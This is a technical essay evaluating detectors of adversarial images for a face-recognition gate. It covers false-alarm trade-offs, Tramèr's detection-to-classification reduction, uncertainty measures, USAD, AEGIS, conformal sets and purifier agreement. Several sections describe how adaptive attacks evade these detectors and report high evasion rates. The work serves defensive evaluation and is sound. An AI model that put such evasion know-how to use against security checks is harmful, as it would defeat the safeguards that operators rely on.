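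A stricter threshold increases the share of flags that are real attacks but makes a pass even less informative. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the verifier caught 21.5% of the ℓ∞ attacks. About 2.1% of flagged inputs would then be attacks, and an input that passed would have about a 0.079% chance of being one.

The operator can't measure the detection rate for the attack he faces, and he can't infer the base rate of attacks from the number of flags. In the example, the detector flags 5.034% of all inputs, compared with 5% if nobody attacks. Yun and colleagues measured a calibration error of 0.58 percentage points, about 17 times as large as this difference.

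### Four outcomes of a system that can refuse

A detection rate also leaves out how the classifier labels the inputs that pass the detector. The system as a whole either labels an input correctly, labels it wrongly, refuses a clean input, or refuses an attack. The next table continues the example, assuming that the classifier labels 93% of clean inputs correctly, that every attack fools it, and that the detector is equally likely to flag a clean input whether or not the classifier labels it correctly.

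| Outcome | Clean inputs | Attacked inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 882,617 | 0 |
| Answered wrongly | 66,433 | 610 |
| Attacked and refused | – | 390 |
| Clean and refused | 49,950 | – |

The last assumption matters because a detector might flag mostly clean inputs that the classifier would get wrong anyway. In the best case, wrong answers on clean inputs would fall from 66,433 to 19,980, and the system would answer 929,070 clean inputs correctly. This system would clearly be more useful, but its detection and false-alarm rates would be the same.

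Similarly, the same detection rate can go with very different numbers of successful attacks, and a gate with a better detector can even let more attacks succeed. Suppose one gate has an ordinary classifier, which every attack fools, and a detector that catches 80% of attacks. Another has a robust classifier, which only 15% of attacks fool, and a detector that catches 30%. The first gate gives wrong answers for 20% of attacked pictures and the second for at most 15%, because the other 85% don't fool its classifier even if the detector misses them.

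A better measure is therefore the share of attacked inputs on which the classifier is wrong and the detector stays silent:

wrong answers let through = (1/n) · Σ 1[C(xᵢ + δᵢ) ≠ yᵢ and A(xᵢ + δᵢ) < τ]

Evaluators should compare this share at a fixed refusal rate on clean inputs, since a system that refuses everything lets no wrong answers through.

Results from Yun and colleagues show how much worse a detector can do when an attack is designed to evade it. Their detector looks for inconsistencies between a classifier's layers. On CIFAR-10, it reached an area under the curve of 99.85% against FGSM, a single-step attack that was not designed to evade the detector, at a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255). They then tested an attack with a smaller budget, 8/255, that was also designed to lower the detector's score. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the system let through wrong answers on 77% to 79% of the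 attacked images, depending on how much weight the attack gave to evasion. A different adaptive attack produced 66% at the same budget and false-alarm rate.

The range of 77% to 79% fell to between 25% and 31% when the system was allowed to refuse half of all clean images. Reporting only the lower figures would make the detector look fairly strong, but few operators would accept a gate that turns away half of all employees.

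Yun and colleagues then put the same kind of detector on a classifier trained on attacked images. With 5% false alarms, undetected wrong answers fell below 7%. So most of the improvement came from changing the classifier, which a detection rate alone would not show. They counted only images that the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack. Such retraining often lowers accuracy on clean images, so an operator would also need to know how many clean images the system answers correctly.

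It might seem simpler to combine everything into one accuracy figure. Yun and colleagues define overall accuracy as

overall accuracy = (1 − p) · (clean inputs answered correctly) + p · (attacked inputs answered correctly or refused)

where p is the share of inputs that carry an attack and each bracket stands for a rate. When p is 0.1%, stopping every attack can add at most 0.1 percentage points, while refusing 5% of clean inputs can cost up to 5 points. An operator who maximised this number would often switch the detector off. That would be sensible for a photo-sorting service but not for a gate, where letting in an impostor is far worse than asking an employee to show a badge. In the example, the detector turns away 128 clean inputs for each attack it stops, so it is worth having only if a successful attack costs more than about 128 unnecessary refusals. (The threshold is lower if some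 of those refusals also prevent ordinary errors.)

### Completeness and soundness

Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, turn the same idea into a formal definition of a defence. A defender trains a classifier and shows it to an attacker, who sends back a batch of inputs. The defender then either flags the whole batch or accepts it. Let e be the error rate that the defender allows on natural inputs. The defence must meet three conditions:

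- **Correctness.** The classifier's error rate on natural inputs is, with high probability, at most e.
- **Completeness.** If the batch consists of natural inputs, the defender accepts it with probability at least c.
- **Soundness.** For every attacker with limited computing power, the probability that the classifier gets more than 7e of the batch wrong and the defender still accepts it is at most s, where s is smaller than c.

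Completeness limits false alarms, which rules out a defence that rejects everything. Soundness limits how often errors occur without an alarm. It is about correct answers, so an attacker can change every picture in a batch without violating it if the changes cause no errors. An attacker who causes many errors but sets off the alarm doesn't violate it either. Neither condition limits the size of the perturbation, so both also cover wigs, masks and any other input the attacker can produce.

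The definition applies to batches, so it is weaker than it may sound to an operator. If e is 1% and the batch contains 1,000 inputs, the attacker has to cause more than 70 errors without a flag before the attack counts against soundness, yet 70 false accepts at a gate would be disastrous. The error rate in the soundness condition also depends on the true labels, so the defender can't check it on live traffic and has to prove it in advance, or at least test it on labelled data.

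So far, proofs of this kind are only theoretical. Głuch and colleagues show that such a defence exists for any task whose possible labelling rules form a sufficiently simple family, even against attackers with unlimited computing power. Under their more general theorem, every task that a defender can learn has at least one of three things: a defence, a watermark hidden in the model, or a "transferable attack". A transferable attack is a set of inputs that cause errors in any model a defender could train, and that no defender with comparable computing power can tell from natural inputs. When the theorem provides a defence, it guarantees only c = 13/24 and s = 11/24, so the defence could reject almost half of all natural batches and still fail against almost half of all attacks.

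They also construct a task in which a transferable attack exists. Half of its natural inputs are encrypted points on a circle, and the attacker sends an encrypted point close to the boundary between two classes. The defender's model is unreliable there, and the defender can't see that the point is unusual without breaking the encryption. This shows that no general method can guarantee soundness for every task, but it doesn't show that a face gate has the same problem, because photographs of faces are not encrypted.

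### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that flagging an attacked image is in one sense as hard as labelling it correctly, though many researchers have assumed that flagging must be easier. Anyone with a detector that works at a budget of ε can use it to build a classifier that works at ε/2, although that classifier may be extremely slow.

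Let g be a system that either gives a label or refuses, and let x be a clean image with label y. The system is robust on x at distance ε if it meets two conditions:

- g(x) = y, so it answers the clean image correctly.
- For every image within ε of x, it gives the label y or refuses.

Now build a classifier h from it. Given an input x̂, which may carry a perturbation, h does the following:

1. It runs g on x̂. If g gives a label, h gives the same label.
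2. If g refuses, h searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that g does not refuse, and gives the label that g gives to that image.
3. If there is no such image, h picks a label at random.

The claim is that if g is robust on x at distance ε, then h gives the label y to every x̂ within ε/2 of x. The proof has four steps:

1. If g answers x̂ directly, its answer must be y, because x̂ lies within ε of x and g is robust there.
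2. If g refuses x̂, the search in step 2 of the construction always succeeds. The clean image x lies within ε/2 of x̂, and g answers x, so there is at least one image to find.
3. The search may find some other image x' instead of x. By the triangle inequality, d(x, x') ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x') ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε. So x' is also within ε of the clean image.
4. Since g is robust on x, it must either refuse x' or label it y. It did not refuse x', so its label is y, and h gives the right answer.

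This holds for each image separately. If g is robust on 75% of images at a budget of 8/255, then h is robust on at least 75% of them at 4/255. The detector doesn't have to be a neural network, and the distance can be any measure that satisfies the triangle inequality. Tramèr points out that the argument mirrors the standard fact that an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

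The search makes h hard to compute. At a budget of 8/255, computing h requires checking up to 4 steps in each direction for every pixel value, which gives up to 9³⁰⁷² candidates for a CIFAR-10 image. There are better search methods than trying every candidate, but none is reliable when g is a neural network.

The reduction also works in the other direction. A classifier that is robust on x at distance ε/2 can be turned into a detector for attacks within distance ε. The detector outputs a label only if the classifier gives that label to every image within ε/2 of the input, and otherwise rejects the input. For an attacked image x̂ within ε of x, some image lies halfway, within ε/2 of both. The classifier gives this midpoint the label y because it is robust around x. If the detector accepts x̂, the classifier gives every image within ε/2 of x̂ the same label as the midpoint, so the output is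 y. However, the detector also rejects clean images near a class boundary, and its guaranteed clean accuracy is only the classifier's robust accuracy.

### Using the reduction as a plausibility check

Researchers have tested robust classifiers more thoroughly than detectors, so they have a better idea of what is achievable. Tramèr therefore translates each detector's claim into the classifier that it would imply. If a paper reports a false-alarm rate, a rate of missed attacks and an error rate on clean images, then

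share of images handled robustly ≥ 1 − (false-alarm rate + missed attacks + clean error rate)

This estimate is cautious because it counts an image twice if the image causes two kinds of failure. A paper that reports only the area under the ROC curve gives no useful figure for this calculation.

Tramèr examined 14 published detectors, including one by Miller and colleagues (2019). Their claim for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 2.9, if true, implied that a slow classifier could reach 75% robust accuracy at a budget of 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. The claims for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier much more robust than any that existed. None of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough, and later attacks defeated many of the detectors. Most of the papers had tested their detectors with attacks that ignored the detector, and treated success against those as success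 against all attacks.

Detection rates can mislead even when the test uses an adaptive attack. Raghuram and colleagues (2021) ran such a test on MNIST's handwritten digits and reported that their detector missed at most 5% of attacks at an ℓ2 budget of 8.9. That budget is much larger than the average distance between an image of one digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker could therefore submit a clean image of another digit, which no detector could flag without raising a false alarm, so the attack they used must have been far from the strongest possible.

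Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier passes the check easily. Subtracting its false alarms (5.55%), missed ℓ∞ attacks (57.23%) and clean errors (about 7%) from 100% leaves roughly 30% at a budget of 8/255. That implies a slow classifier with 30% robust accuracy at 4/255, well below the 79% of an existing classifier that Tramèr lists. The verifier's result is therefore not suspicious, and its modest detection rate is more believable than a very high one would be.

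Yun and colleagues' result for the retrained classifier is harder to judge because it leaves out images that the classifier misclassified before any perturbation. If the classifier labels 85% of clean images correctly, their figures imply a robust accuracy of about 74% at 4/255, which is plausible. If its clean accuracy is above about 90%, the implied robust accuracy would exceed 79%, and the claim would need much more scrutiny.

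A failed check does not prove that a detector's claims are false, because the classifier those claims imply is slow. A fast detector might exist even where every equally robust classifier takes impractically long to run. Tramèr knows of no way to rule this out, and other researchers have constructed artificial tasks in which learning a robust classifier is possible but takes too much computation. His theorem does not show that learning a robust detector is hard for such tasks.

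He argues that extra computation is unlikely to help with ordinary photographs. Classifiers trained on attacked images can reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images but do much worse on new ones, which suggests that they lack data, not computing power. The reduction adds no training data, and its extra computation happens only after training, when it labels an image. Methods that come with a mathematical proof provide indirect support, since their published results for classifiers at ε/2 and detectors at ε agree to within about two percentage points. The argument is reasonable, but it rests on what researchers have built so far, and the 79% benchmark comes from a classifier published in 2021.

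The reduction also has two limits unrelated to speed. It covers attackers who can use any perturbation within the budget, so a detector may still catch most of the attacks that careless attackers send. It also requires a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality. Researchers usually measure an adversarial patch, such as a printed sticker, by the number of neighbouring pixels it covers, and that measure does not satisfy the inequality. The theorem therefore does not establish whether detecting a sticker on a visitor's forehead is easier than recognising the visitor despite it.

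## Model uncertainty as a warning of attack

Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier requires training a second network. A detector can avoid this by using the classifier's own uncertainty. If the gate's network gives no clear answer for a picture, the system rejects the picture and sends the visitor to a guard. This method requires no examples of attacks, and most classifiers already compute the numbers it uses.

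### Four measures of uncertainty

For each class k, a classifier first computes a raw output z_k and then converts these outputs into probabilities p_k that add up to 1. Three common measures need only one such run:

confidence = max p_k, the highest class probability

entropy = H(p) = −Σ p_k · log₂ p_k

energy = −log Σ exp(z_k)

A detector treats low confidence, high entropy or high energy as suspicious. Entropy is 0 bits when one class has probability 1, and highest when all classes are equally likely. Energy is calculated from the model's raw outputs and reflects their overall level, which is lost when they are converted to probabilities. With two classes, raw outputs of 10 and 5 give a confidence of 99.3%, and so do raw outputs of 2 and −3, but the energies are about −10 and −2. The lower outputs in the second case may mean that the picture is unlike the training data.

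Mutual information needs several predictions for the same picture. They can come from an ensemble of networks trained on the same task from different starting points, or from one network with dropout, which switches off a random set of its units on each run. If member m gives the probabilities p⁽ᵐ⁾ and p̄ is the average over M members, then

I = H(p̄) − (1/M) · Σ H(p⁽ᵐ⁾)

Mutual information is the entropy of an ensemble's average prediction minus the average entropy of its members' predictions. It is high only when the members' predictions differ.

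### Ambiguous pictures and unfamiliar ones

A classifier can be uncertain because the picture is ambiguous or because the training data don't settle the answer. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) uses the standard names for these, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. For example, a handwritten digit may lie halfway between a 1 and a 7, and more training would not remove that aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty arises when networks that fit the training images equally well can still give different answers. Entropy measures both kinds together, while mutual information measures only epistemic uncertainty.

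An example with two classes, A and B, shows the difference. All values are in bits.

| Members' predictions | Entropy of the average | Average entropy of members | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50/50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Half certain of A, half certain of B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All moved to 99/1 by an attack | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

If every model in an ensemble gives two classes equal probability, the picture is probably ambiguous, whereas a split in which some models strongly favor one class and the rest strongly favor the other suggests that the picture is unfamiliar. But if an attack makes every model give the wrong class a probability close to 1, the uncertainty values are like those for a clear, familiar photograph, so any threshold that accepts such photographs also accepts the attacked picture.

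An attack doesn't even have to move every member. Entropy is never negative, so the formula implies

I ≤ H(p̄)

If the average prediction is 99/1, mutual information cannot exceed 0.08 bits, however much the ensemble members disagree. Smith and Gal point out that most attacks are designed to raise the probability of a wrong class or lower that of the right one, and a confident wrong answer has low entropy. An attacker can therefore lower both entropy and mutual information without knowing that anyone is checking them.

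### Are attacked pictures unfamiliar to the model?

The argument for using uncertainty as a warning of attack is that natural photographs make up a tiny part of all possible images, and an attack moves a picture out of that part. The training data provide little information about the right answer for such a picture, so the model's uncertainty should rise. High uncertainty would then be a sign of attack, and low uncertainty a sign that the input is clean.

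*Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning* (2017) studied Bayesian networks, which average over many plausible settings of their weights, and found that uncertainty rose with the strength of the attack. Smith and Gal found that mutual information responded to unfamiliar images but not to merely ambiguous ones. They blended pairs of handwritten digits in two ways. When they averaged the pixels, which gives a double exposure unlike any real digit, mutual information peaked between the two originals. When they used a generative model to produce plausible but ambiguous digits, mutual information stayed roughly constant and only entropy rose.

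They also found that the dropout network confidently classified some nonsense images from the same generative model, one of them as a 2. Combining several dropout networks closed some of these gaps in the uncertainty estimate, but an attacker needs only one remaining gap within reach.

The results on real photographs were mixed. Smith and Gal trained a network with dropout to tell cats from dogs and ran it 20 times on each picture. The table shows the area under the ROC curve for attacks that changed the label, at an ℓ∞ budget of 5 (presumably 5/255). The unattacked group included pictures with random noise.

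| Attack | Area, entropy | Area, mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Many small steps (BIM) | 6.2% | 73.3% |
| Many small steps with momentum (MIM) | 4.1% | 66.9% |
| One step (FGM) | 46.5% | 49.7% |

Under the many-step attacks, attacked pictures almost always had lower entropy than unattacked ones, so using high entropy as a warning would mostly flag the wrong pictures. Mutual information detected these attacks better than chance, but its area under the curve of about 70% would be poor for a gate. Against the one-step attack, mutual information was no better than guessing. None of the three attacks was designed to manipulate mutual information.

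Later attacks targeted the uncertainty estimate itself. *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings* (2018) reports images that look like the originals but that Bayesian networks misclassify without unusual uncertainty. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) tested attacks designed to produce wrong uncertainty estimates and found ensembles the least robust of the methods it tested. Low uncertainty is useful only because it usually accompanies a correct answer, and *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) describes such attacks as attempts to disrupt that correlation. Simpler measures do no better. In Vashagh and Razavi-Far's adaptive tests, more than 99% of attacks passed the confidence and energy detectors.

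Smith and Gal thought dropout was the weak point because it only crudely approximates a true Bayesian average, and they expected better approximations to be harder to fool. In *Attacking Bayes* (2024), Feng, Rudner and colleagues tested this with networks trained by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that samples plausible weights more faithfully. Even relatively simple attacks fooled these networks, and using Bayesian uncertainty to detect adversarial inputs also failed. The researchers also found conceptual and experimental errors in earlier papers that had called Bayesian neural networks inherently robust.

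High uncertainty does not show that a picture has been attacked either, because unattacked pictures can also be unfamiliar. *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning* found very similar uncertainty for attacked pictures and for pictures with random noise. At the gate, an employee might arrive with a bandaged face or in thick fog. Suppose 1 picture in 100 is unusual in this way, 1 in 1,000 carries an attack, and a detector flags all of these pictures and no others. Only 1 in 11 flagged pictures then carries an attack, even though the detector measures unfamiliarity perfectly.

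### USAD: testing a batch of pictures

A signal that is too weak to detect in one picture may become clear across many. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, June 2026) presents a detector that judges a batch of recent pictures together. The operator compares the batch with a reference set of clean pictures, using features, which are the classifier's activations just before its output. "Uncertainty" here means variation in these features, not doubt about the label.

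USAD combines two measures. One is the spread of the features within a set,

V = 1 − (average similarity between pairs of pictures)

where similarity runs from 0 to 1, and the detector takes the squared difference between V for the reference set and V for the batch. For the other, it adds random noise to each picture 200 times, records how the features vary together, and compares these patterns between the sets. The expectation is that attacked pictures lie close to class boundaries and so respond less stably to noise.

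To set the threshold, the detector pools the two sets, splits the pictures at random into groups of the original sizes, and recomputes the combined measure. It repeats this many times and raises an alarm if the original value is higher than about 95% of the values from the random splits. If the batch is clean and comes from the same source as the reference set, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

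Zhou and colleagues tested USAD against an attacker who knew the measure and searched for perturbations that fooled the classifier while keeping the measure low. The table gives detection rates on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 4/255, with every image in the batch attacked.

| Measure | Batch of 10, ordinary attack | Batch of 10, adaptive attack | Batch of 50, ordinary attack | Batch of 50, adaptive attack |
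|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature spread alone | 100% | 18.6% | 100% | 61.4% |
| Response to noise alone | 48.6% | 38.8% | 100% | 91.4% |
| Both (USAD) | 100% | 81.8% | 100% | 100% |

The adaptive attacker could hide the change in spread fairly well but had more trouble hiding the response to noise. With batches of 50, the combination still detected every attack.

But that result depends on the attack. A different adaptive attack, which also minimized the size of each perturbation, reduced USAD's detection rate to 44.8% in batches of 50. Its perturbations had an average ℓ2 length of 0.072, while the 4/255 budget allows up to about 0.87, so there was much less to detect. PFD, a recent detector that checks images one at a time, detected none of these attacks.

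Real batches would also contain mostly clean pictures. The next results are for an ordinary attack at 8/255 with 100 reference pictures:

| Share of the batch that carries an attack | Detection, batch of 100 | Detection, batch of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83.9% | 96.1% |
| 5% | 27.3% | 39.6% |
| 2% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 1% | 8.9% | 6.7% |

At 1%, the detector raised the alarm about as often as it would on clean batches. Larger batches help only a little, because the precision of the comparison also depends on the reference set. With n reference pictures and m in the batch, the effective sample size is

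n · m / (n + m)

which is 50 for two sets of 100 and only 91 when the batch grows to 1,000. Zhou and colleagues show that halving the share of attacks calls for roughly four times the effective sample size. For the gate, where we assumed one attack in 1,000 pictures, matching the 83.9% in the top row would therefore take an effective sample of about 500,000, or a million pictures in each set. By the time the operator had collected such a batch, about a thousand attacks would have gone by.

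Such a large test would also react to very small changes unrelated to any attack, because it checks only whether two sets differ. Even with batches of 50, clean images from CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set with the same ten classes, triggered the two component measures 9.75% and 7.77% of the time. When the thresholds were raised until only 1% of these batches caused an alarm, detection stayed above 99% for batches made up entirely of attacked images. An operator could adjust the thresholds in the same way using images from a foggy week, provided the operator knew those images were clean.

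A USAD alarm applies to the batch as a whole. The method can rank the images by how much each contributed to the alarm, but its guarantee doesn't cover that ranking.

### AEGIS: evidence about a single picture

*AEGIS*, a detector from June 2026 that only shares its name with the avatar protection mentioned earlier, judges each picture separately. It works in three stages:

1. A network trained on clean and attacked pictures sorts the input into one of six categories: clean, or one of five kinds of attack.
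2. The system makes ten altered copies, for example by flipping, blurring or compressing the picture, and runs an image classifier on them. It records five numbers: how often the label changes, how many copies disagree with the majority, how stable the early and middle layers are, and the average entropy.
3. A small evidential classifier turns these five numbers into a final category and an uncertainty score.

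Evidential learning goes back to *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (2018). Instead of one set of probabilities, the network outputs an amount of evidence e_k ≥ 0 for each of K categories, which defines a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible sets of probabilities. With

α_k = e_k + 1 and S = Σ α_k

the expected probability of category k is α_k / S and the uncertainty is u = K / S. For six categories with no evidence at all, every probability is 1/6 and u is 1. If the network finds 54 units of evidence for "clean" and none for anything else, the probability of "clean" is 55/60, or 92%, and u is 0.1. If it finds 9 units for each category, every probability is 1/6 again but u is still 0.1. The score can therefore separate conflicting evidence from missing evidence, and it needs only one run of the evidential network.

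On Tiny ImageNet, a benchmark of small photographs in 200 classes, the area under the ROC curve was 96.1% for the one-step attack FGSM and 94.2% for the many-step attack PGD. It was lower for attacks that add a patch (91.0%), change the texture or context (89.4%), or rotate and warp the picture (88.3%). It was 86.5% for a combination of PGD and warping that was absent from training. Replacing the evidential classifier with an ordinary one lowered the overall area from 92.1% to 85.8%.

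*AEGIS* assumes an attacker with full knowledge of the image classifier, but reports no test against one who also knows about the detector and tries to keep the detector's five numbers normal. The experience with confidence and energy is a reason to expect much lower figures in such a test. *AEGIS* also leaves unclear how its evidential classifier, which trains only on clean pictures, learns to tell five kinds of attack apart.

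It reports only one operating point, for the first stage, which recognised 89.6% of attacked pictures and rejected 3.8% of clean ones. By the odds formula from the previous section, a pass would divide the odds of an attack by about nine. That is much stronger evidence than a pass from Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier, but it applies to kinds of attack the network had trained on, from an attacker who wasn't trying to evade it.

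### Training the uncertainty to withstand attack

Developers can also train the classifier so that its uncertainty remains reliable under attack. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compares classifiers that are trained on attacked images and refuse the images whose predictions have the highest entropy. If at most 5% of the accepted answers may be wrong, a classifier trained with IKL-AT, one of the strongest existing training methods, can accept only 23% of CIFAR-10 images attacked at 8/255, although it labels about 55% of them correctly. It could accept about 58% if every wrong answer had higher entropy than every right one.

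Higher accuracy did not reliably lead to better refusals. IKL-AT labelled an average of 69.90% of clean and attacked images correctly, compared with 68.05% for basic training on attacked images. But averaged over all possible refusal rates, it let slightly more wrong answers through (8.00% of all images, compared with 7.85%).

Sournac and colleagues propose an evidential classifier, EV-AT, which is trained to keep its evidence stable under the perturbations that change it most. It reached 71.84% accuracy and let through 6.52%, better than the other methods on both. The main tests used AutoAttack and PGD, which search for wrong labels but don't also try to lower entropy, so the true figures may be worse. An operator also couldn't set the 5% limit for attacked pictures without labelled examples of the attack they face.

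### Conformal prediction sets

A system can also express uncertainty by returning several labels. In conformal prediction, it outputs the set

C(x) = {y : s(x, y) ≥ q}

where s(x, y) measures how well label y fits picture x, for example the class probability, and q is a threshold from labelled calibration pictures. With 999 of these and a target of 95%, q is the 50th lowest score that any of them gives to its own true label. By the same ranking argument as for the detector threshold in the previous section, the score of a new picture's true label falls below q at most 5% of the time. In general,

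P(true label is in C(x)) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the error rate the operator has chosen. This property is called coverage. It requires no label for the new picture, and as *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) points out, it holds whatever the classifier's accuracy. A poor classifier simply produces larger sets. But the 95% is an average. If a tenth of the pictures are foggy, coverage could be 99% on the clear ones and about 60% on the foggy ones.

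The argument depends on exchangeability: every order of the calibration pictures and the new one is equally likely. An attacker breaks this by changing only the new picture, in a way that lowers the score of its true label. That score then tends to rank near the bottom. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) credits Gendler and colleagues with showing in 2022 that ordinary conformal sets lose their coverage under such perturbations. As with accuracy, the overall coverage rate barely changes when attacks are rare.

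The attacker may also want larger sets. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes perturbations that enlarge the set until it is hardly informative. If a gate calls a guard whenever the set contains both "employee" and "someone else", such perturbations would keep the guard busy checking genuine staff.

Robust versions of conformal prediction restore coverage for perturbations of size at most ε. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) requires the set for the attacked picture x̃ to contain the true label with probability at least 1 − α for any x̃ within ε of the clean picture x. The system receives only x̃, so it calculates an upper limit on the score that each label could have on any picture within ε of x̃, and includes the label if that limit reaches q. Because x is one of those pictures, every label in the ordinary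 set for x is also in the robust set for x̃.

The robust set is usually larger than the ordinary one. Suppose q is 0.10 and the classifier gives a picture probabilities of 0.62 for cat, 0.21 for dog, 0.07 for fox and 0.04 for deer, with six other classes sharing the rest. The ordinary set is cat and dog. If a perturbation within the budget can change any score by at most 0.04, the robust set must include every label with a score of at least 0.06, which adds fox. If the possible change is 0.10, the robust set contains all ten labels, so the guarantee still holds but the operator learns nothing from the set.

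Set size therefore depends on how tightly the method can limit the change in the score. Networks with a Lipschitz bound help because their design limits how fast the output can change with the input. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* reports that two methods from 2024 made robust sets significantly smaller without losing coverage. These methods do not show whether a picture has been perturbed, and their guarantee does not hold for perturbations larger than ε.

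Many robust methods also need a lot of computation, because they estimate the limits from many noisy copies of each picture. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) uses only one noisy copy, but its guarantee is weaker. Earlier methods ensure that if the ordinary set for the clean picture contains the true label, the robust set for the attacked picture does too. The one-copy method ensures coverage only on average over the random noise, and an attacker who knew the noise in advance could break this guarantee.

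## Agreement between purifiers

An operator with a purifier can classify each picture twice, once as it arrived and once after purification. If the answers differ, the purifier has probably removed something that was influencing the classifier, possibly an adversarial perturbation. With several purifiers, the operator can also check whether the classifier gives the same answer after each one. Neither check requires labels for live pictures or examples of attacks. The reliability of agreement depends mainly on how often different purifiers fail on the same picture.

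### How the two tests work

The before-and-after test uses one purifier P:

1. Run the classifier on the picture x' as it arrived and record the class probabilities p(x').
2. Purify the picture, run the same classifier on the copy and record p(P(x')).
3. Add up the differences over all classes k:

s(x') = Σ |p_k(x') − p_k(P(x'))|

4. Flag the picture if the score is above a threshold τ. Otherwise, give the classifier's answer.

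The score runs from 0 to 2. Suppose a picture gets a probability of 0.90 for cat, 0.08 for dog and 0.02 for a third class, and its purified copy gets 0.84, 0.12 and 0.04. The score is 0.12. If the copy instead gets 0.15, 0.80 and 0.05, the score is 1.50.

The threshold can come from clean pictures alone, by the ranking procedure described earlier for detectors.

At the gate, the test compares similarity scores instead of class probabilities. The earlier picture scored 0.74 after purification, just above the 0.71 needed to open the door. Suppose it had scored 0.93 before purification, and that purification changes the score by more than 0.12 for only 1% of clean pictures. The test would then send the visitor to a guard because the score changed by 0.19, although the purified picture alone would have opened the door.

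The second test uses several purifiers P₁ to P_m that work in different ways, for example a blur, JPEG compression and a diffusion model:

1. Make one purified copy with each purifier.
2. Run the same classifier on the original picture and on every copy.
3. Compute the before-and-after score for each copy and keep the largest one.
4. Flag the picture if this largest score is above a threshold, which again comes from clean pictures.

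The operator should calibrate one threshold for the largest of the purifiers' scores. If he instead gave each of three purifiers its own threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate, and flagged a picture when any score exceeded its threshold, the overall false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 5% to 15%.

A simpler version compares only the final labels and gives no answer unless they all match. This is stricter than a vote, which gives an answer even when the labels differ. *VoteTRANS* (Nguyen-Son, Hidano and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to text by comparing the label of a passage with the labels of altered versions.

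Running one randomized purifier several times is a weaker test than running several different purifiers. The runs differ only in their random numbers, so if the purifier fails to remove a perturbation for any other reason, it will fail on most runs.

### Feature squeezing

The idea goes back to *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017), which argues that images contain far more detail than a classifier needs and that an attacker can exploit the excess. Xu, Evans and Qi "squeezed" each image by smoothing it or reducing the number of colour levels, then compared the classifier's predictions before and after.

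Colour reduction shows why this can work and how it can fail. Suppose a squeezer rounds each pixel value from 0 to 255 to the nearest of 16 levels, which are 17 steps apart. If a pixel's value is 119, which is one of the levels, an attacker who can change it by up to 8 steps can only reach values from 111 to 127, and these all round back to 119. But if the pixel's value is 127, changing it to 128 makes it round to 136 instead of 119, so the squeezer enlarges a change of 1 step to 17.

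A follow-up, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), gives the score in the form used above. It warns that relying only on the model's prediction for the squeezed image may give attackers new ways to fool the model, and recommends comparing that prediction with the one for the original image instead.

Xu and colleagues tested a combination of several squeezers against eleven attacks. They detected 98% of attacked handwritten digits and 85% of attacked CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures, with about 5% false alarms. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a later review, concludes that such a combination is necessary because there are different types of attack. None of the eleven attacks took the defence into account. The review notes that an attacker who does so must fool the classifier and also keep the difference between its outputs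 before and after squeezing small. Xu and colleagues expected this to make the attacker's task considerably harder, but said they could not guarantee that such an attack would fail.

They also make a good argument for detection in general. An attacker who has to probe a system many times may trigger the detector on failed attempts before finding a picture that works. At a gate, several flagged attempts in a row would be a reason to check the person there more closely, even if none of the pictures opened it.

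### From agreement to harmlessness

Whether a picture is harmless depends on the answer for the clean original, which the operator doesn't have, so he has to reason from the copies:

1. A purifier usually weakens a perturbation enough to bring back the original answer.
2. Purifiers that work differently fail on different pictures.
3. If a perturbation were still changing the answer, at least one purifier would therefore probably have brought the original answer back, and the answers would differ.
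4. The answers agree, so the picture is probably harmless.

The argument depends on the second premise. Suppose that each of three purifiers fails on 20% of attacked pictures, meaning that the answer for its copy differs from the answer for the clean original. If the failures are independent, all three fail together on

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%

of attacked pictures. Now suppose that a shared cause accounts for 16 of the 20 percentage points. On 16% of attacked pictures, something defeats all three purifiers at once. On the other 84%, each purifier fails independently with a probability of 4/84, which adds the missing 4 points. All three then fail together on

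0.16 + 0.84 × (4/84)³ ≈ 16.01%

of attacked pictures, twenty times as many. The table gives the full result for a gate, where the only answers are "open" and "refuse", so that three wrong answers always match. It assumes that the test compares the answers for the three purified copies.

| Attacked pictures | Independent failures | Shared cause behind 16 of the 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| All three answers right | 51.2% | 72.6% |
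| Answers differ, picture refused | 48.0% | 11.4% |
| All three answers wrong | 0.8% | 16.0% |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 1.5% | 18.1% |

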